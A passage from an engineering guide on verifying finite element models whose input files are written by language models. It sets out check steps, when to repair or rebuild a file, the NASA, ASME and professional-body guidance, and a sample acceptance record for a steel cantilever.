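| 2 | Write down the predictions and tolerances | 20 minutes | A wanted result has no estimate or bound |
| 3 | Compare the input file with the specification | 20 minutes | Any item is violated or unresolved |
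| 4 | Run a coarse mesh; check forces, moments, mass and free-body frequencies | 15 minutes | A value differs from the specification |
| 5 | Compare deflection, stress and frequency with the predictions | 5 minutes | A value lies outside its interval |
| 6 | Run an altered copy as a known case | 15 minutes | The answer differs from theory |
| 7 | Refine the mesh | 30 minutes and solver time | The error band is wider than the tolerance |
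| 8 | Build a second model or test the real part | Days | The results disagree |

Refinement comes late because refining a model with the wrong load wastes computation. A poor mesh can make a correct setup fail step 5, as with F6, and the engineer then has to do step 7 earlier. If step 2 gives no bound for a result the engineer wants, the engineer should plan a second model or a measurement from the start.

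When a check fails, the engineer should first recheck the expected value, then look for the cause. Correcting the file is reasonable if the engineer can name the faulty line, knows the right value and its source, and can explain the size of the discrepancy. For example, all three conditions are met when a deflection is five times too large because the file applies the total load of 1,000 N to each of five nodes instead of dividing it among them.

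Taverniers and colleagues provide some evidence that small corrections can work. Their agent repaired three planted defects with one local edit each. In one case, they compared the repaired simulation with the original at 495 points in the results, and all matched. But they had chosen defects that the agent was built to repair, so we can learn little from this about harder ones.

Rebuilding the finite element model is safer than repairing it if nobody can find the cause, if the language model misread the request, or if a second, unrelated fault turns up. A misreading can affect many lines, and two unrelated faults suggest that there are more. The language model should write the new file in a fresh session, with the corrected specification but not the old file.

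It is sensible to rebuild the model after two failed corrections. Taverniers and colleagues' agent gets at most two retries after a check on the results fails. A warning or a missing result also prevents acceptance but doesn't start a repair, because the file may be correct.

### Checks to repeat after a change

The engineer must repeat every check on a regenerated file, even if the request hasn't changed, because a language model can write a different file each time. Only the specification and the predictions can be reused. After a smaller edit, the engineer should compare the old and new files and repeat the checks that the change could affect.

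| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Whole file | All |
| Load | Input comparison, force and moment sums, deflection, stress |
| Support | Input comparison, frequencies with and without supports, reaction at each support, deflection, stress |
| Material or section | Input comparison, deflection, stress, frequency, mass, known case |
| Mesh or element type | Node sets, force and moment sums, mass, deflection, stress, known case, refinement |
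| Time step or solver settings | Wanted results, with a second setting for comparison |
| Solver version | Known case and wanted results |

Solver settings are easy to overlook. Taverniers and colleagues increased the first time step of a simulation from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and switched off a feature that steadies the solver's iterations. The altered run passed all the physics checks, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.57 per cent.

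If a script runs the quick checks, it is simplest to repeat all of them every time and use the table only for the slow ones.

### How much checking is enough

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) scales the effort by how bad a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the model. A red rating means the project should follow the whole standard. A yellow rating leaves this to the project's managers and technical authority, and a green rating means there is no pressing need to follow it.

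| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Suppose the reference cantilever holds a 100 kg toolbox just above a workshop floor. The consequence of a failure is minor, because it would only bend a cheap steel bar. The model's influence is also minor, because the engineer can hang a weight on the bar and measure the deflection. The case is therefore green. After the deflection check alone, the model still has an 11 per cent chance of being wrong. If a failure costs 200 euros, the expected loss is 22 euros, which justifies a quick input comparison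 but not a day of refinement.

Suppose the same beam holds a 100 kg winch above a walkway. A failure could kill someone, which NASA classes as catastrophic. If the model is the only evidence, its influence is controlling and the case is red. A credible second model lowers the influence to significant, but the case is still red. A load test on the installed beam can lower the influence further and make the case yellow, but no amount of evidence makes it green. This beam needs all eight steps, a review by another engineer, and a specification that includes the jerk when the winch starts and stops.

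Skipping quick checks has caused damage. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab that a contractor built with less than half the reinforcement it needed. The slab cracked and required major strengthening. Nobody had checked the modelling or made a basic hand calculation, and there was no independent review. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* describes a slab that was too weak because the designer had modelled the blockwork wall above it as a concrete shell. A concrete wall can span like a deep beam and take load off the slab, but blockwork can't be relied on to do this. Comparing the model's inputs with the specification finds such an error only if the specification includes the wall's material and how it carries load.

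### What standards and professional bodies require

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the best-known standards for verification and validation. Its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), known as V&V 10, is the most relevant to the cantilever. It provides a common language, a framework and general guidance, and ASME reaffirmed it in 2025.

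ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), or V&V 40, covers medical devices and is still the current edition. Under this standard, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be (ASME, 2026). ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies this to the metal tray of an artificial knee. The model is used to identify the weakest size for a fatigue test. If it identified the wrong size, the laboratory would test a stronger tray, and the weakest could reach patients untested.

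NASA-STD-7009B has 43 requirements but sets no pass marks. It is binding only where a programme or contract cites it. Engineers must record where the inputs came from and explain any solver warnings. When they report results, they must point out any unmet acceptance criteria and broken assumptions, and estimate the effect of each. They must also give the uncertainty as a number or a description, or state plainly that they have no estimate. The standard warns against combining its separate ratings into one score, so that good verification can't make up for poor input data.

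In the handbook to this standard, NASA (2026) recognises that AI may produce a model's inputs or automate part of the work, and says that assessments must then address the effect on credibility. The handbook has little guidance on generated input files. Most of its advice on AI concerns models trained to predict how a system behaves, and NASA notes that the standard may apply less well to chatbots that support the work.

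NAFEMS recommends a rough hand calculation. In a talk at its 2025 congress, Young (2025), of the safety company UL Solutions, urged simulation engineers to adopt structured approaches to AI safety, but the talk is not NAFEMS guidance.

*Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, says that engineers are personally responsible for the work they sign off and can't delegate that responsibility to a tool. It says they should approve only work that they understand and can justify. The note puts any use of AI that influences design decisions in its high-risk tier, which calls for formal verification and validation, traceable data and independent review. Read literally, this includes the toolbox bracket, which NASA's matrix rates as green. NASA's approach seems more practical for small jobs, because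 it takes into account what would happen if the model were wrong.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* likewise holds the person who used the language model responsible for the work. It says that language models can't currently serve as independent checkers, and that a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check work issued for review. For the two highest check categories in the British standard for roads and bridges, the designer must record which language model was used, and the checker may not use that model or any tool built on it.

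This advice relies partly on an outdated answer from GPT-4 about how unreliable language models are at arithmetic. The rule about separate models is still sound, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists creating finite element models among the uses of AI. It says the law in many places requires "competent persons" to carry out design. It also asks firms to be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected. They can trace these projects only if each project's records name the language model and its version.

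### The acceptance record

An engineer should accept a model only if no check has failed, no open item could change a wanted result by more than its tolerance, and someone has confirmed the loads against the original requirement. The record should fit on one page. The example below is for the generated cantilever file after its load and density were corrected. The names, dates and mesh error are illustrative, and the other results are those of a correct model.

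| Entry | Reference cantilever |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tip deflection and root stress under a static load; first vertical frequency |
| Requirement | Drawing RC-01, revision B: 1,000 N downwards at the free end; second reader agrees |
| Specification | 500 mm long, 20 mm wide, 50 mm deep; E = 210,000 MPa, Poisson's ratio 0.3, density 7.85 × 10⁻⁹ tonne/mm³, yield stress 355 MPa; rigid wall; linear analysis; quadratic solid elements |
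| File | cantilever.inp, version 2, with root.nam; checksums saved with the results; solver CalculiX 2.22 |
| Changes | Version 1 had 1,000 N on each of five nodes and a density in kg/mm³; all checks repeated on version 2 |
| Language models | Claude Opus 5 wrote the file; GPT-6 Astra compared it with the specification in a fresh session |
| Input comparison | All items satisfied; the engineer read every quoted line |
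| Predictions | Written on 3 December 2026, before the first run |

| Quantity | Predicted | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip deflection (mm) | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Stress 100 mm from the wall (MPa) | 48 | 46.6 to 49.4 | 48 |
| Root stress, from the moment at the wall (MPa) | 60 | 59 to 61 | 60 |
| First vertical frequency (Hz) | 166 | 162 to 169 | 166 |
| Vertical force at the wall (N) | 1,000 | 999 to 1,001 | 1,000 |
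| Moment at the wall (N·mm) | 500,000 | 499,500 to 500,500 | 500,000 |
| Mass (tonne) | 0.003925 | 0.00392 to 0.00393 | 0.003925 |
| Average lengthening under a pull (mm) | 0.00238 | 0.00236 to 0.00240 | 0.00238 |
| Mesh error in the deflection | None | Below 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

| Entry | Reference cantilever |
|---|---|
| Open items | The beam's own weight would add 1.5 per cent to the deflection; the engineer has chosen to leave it out. The real wall will give a little, and nobody has measured how much. |
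| Uncertainty | About 3 per cent with a rigid wall; no estimate for the real wall |
| Decision | Accepted for the quantities listed, with this load and a rigid wall. A change to the file, the drawing or the solver requires a new decision. |
| Responsible engineer | Name, signature and date |
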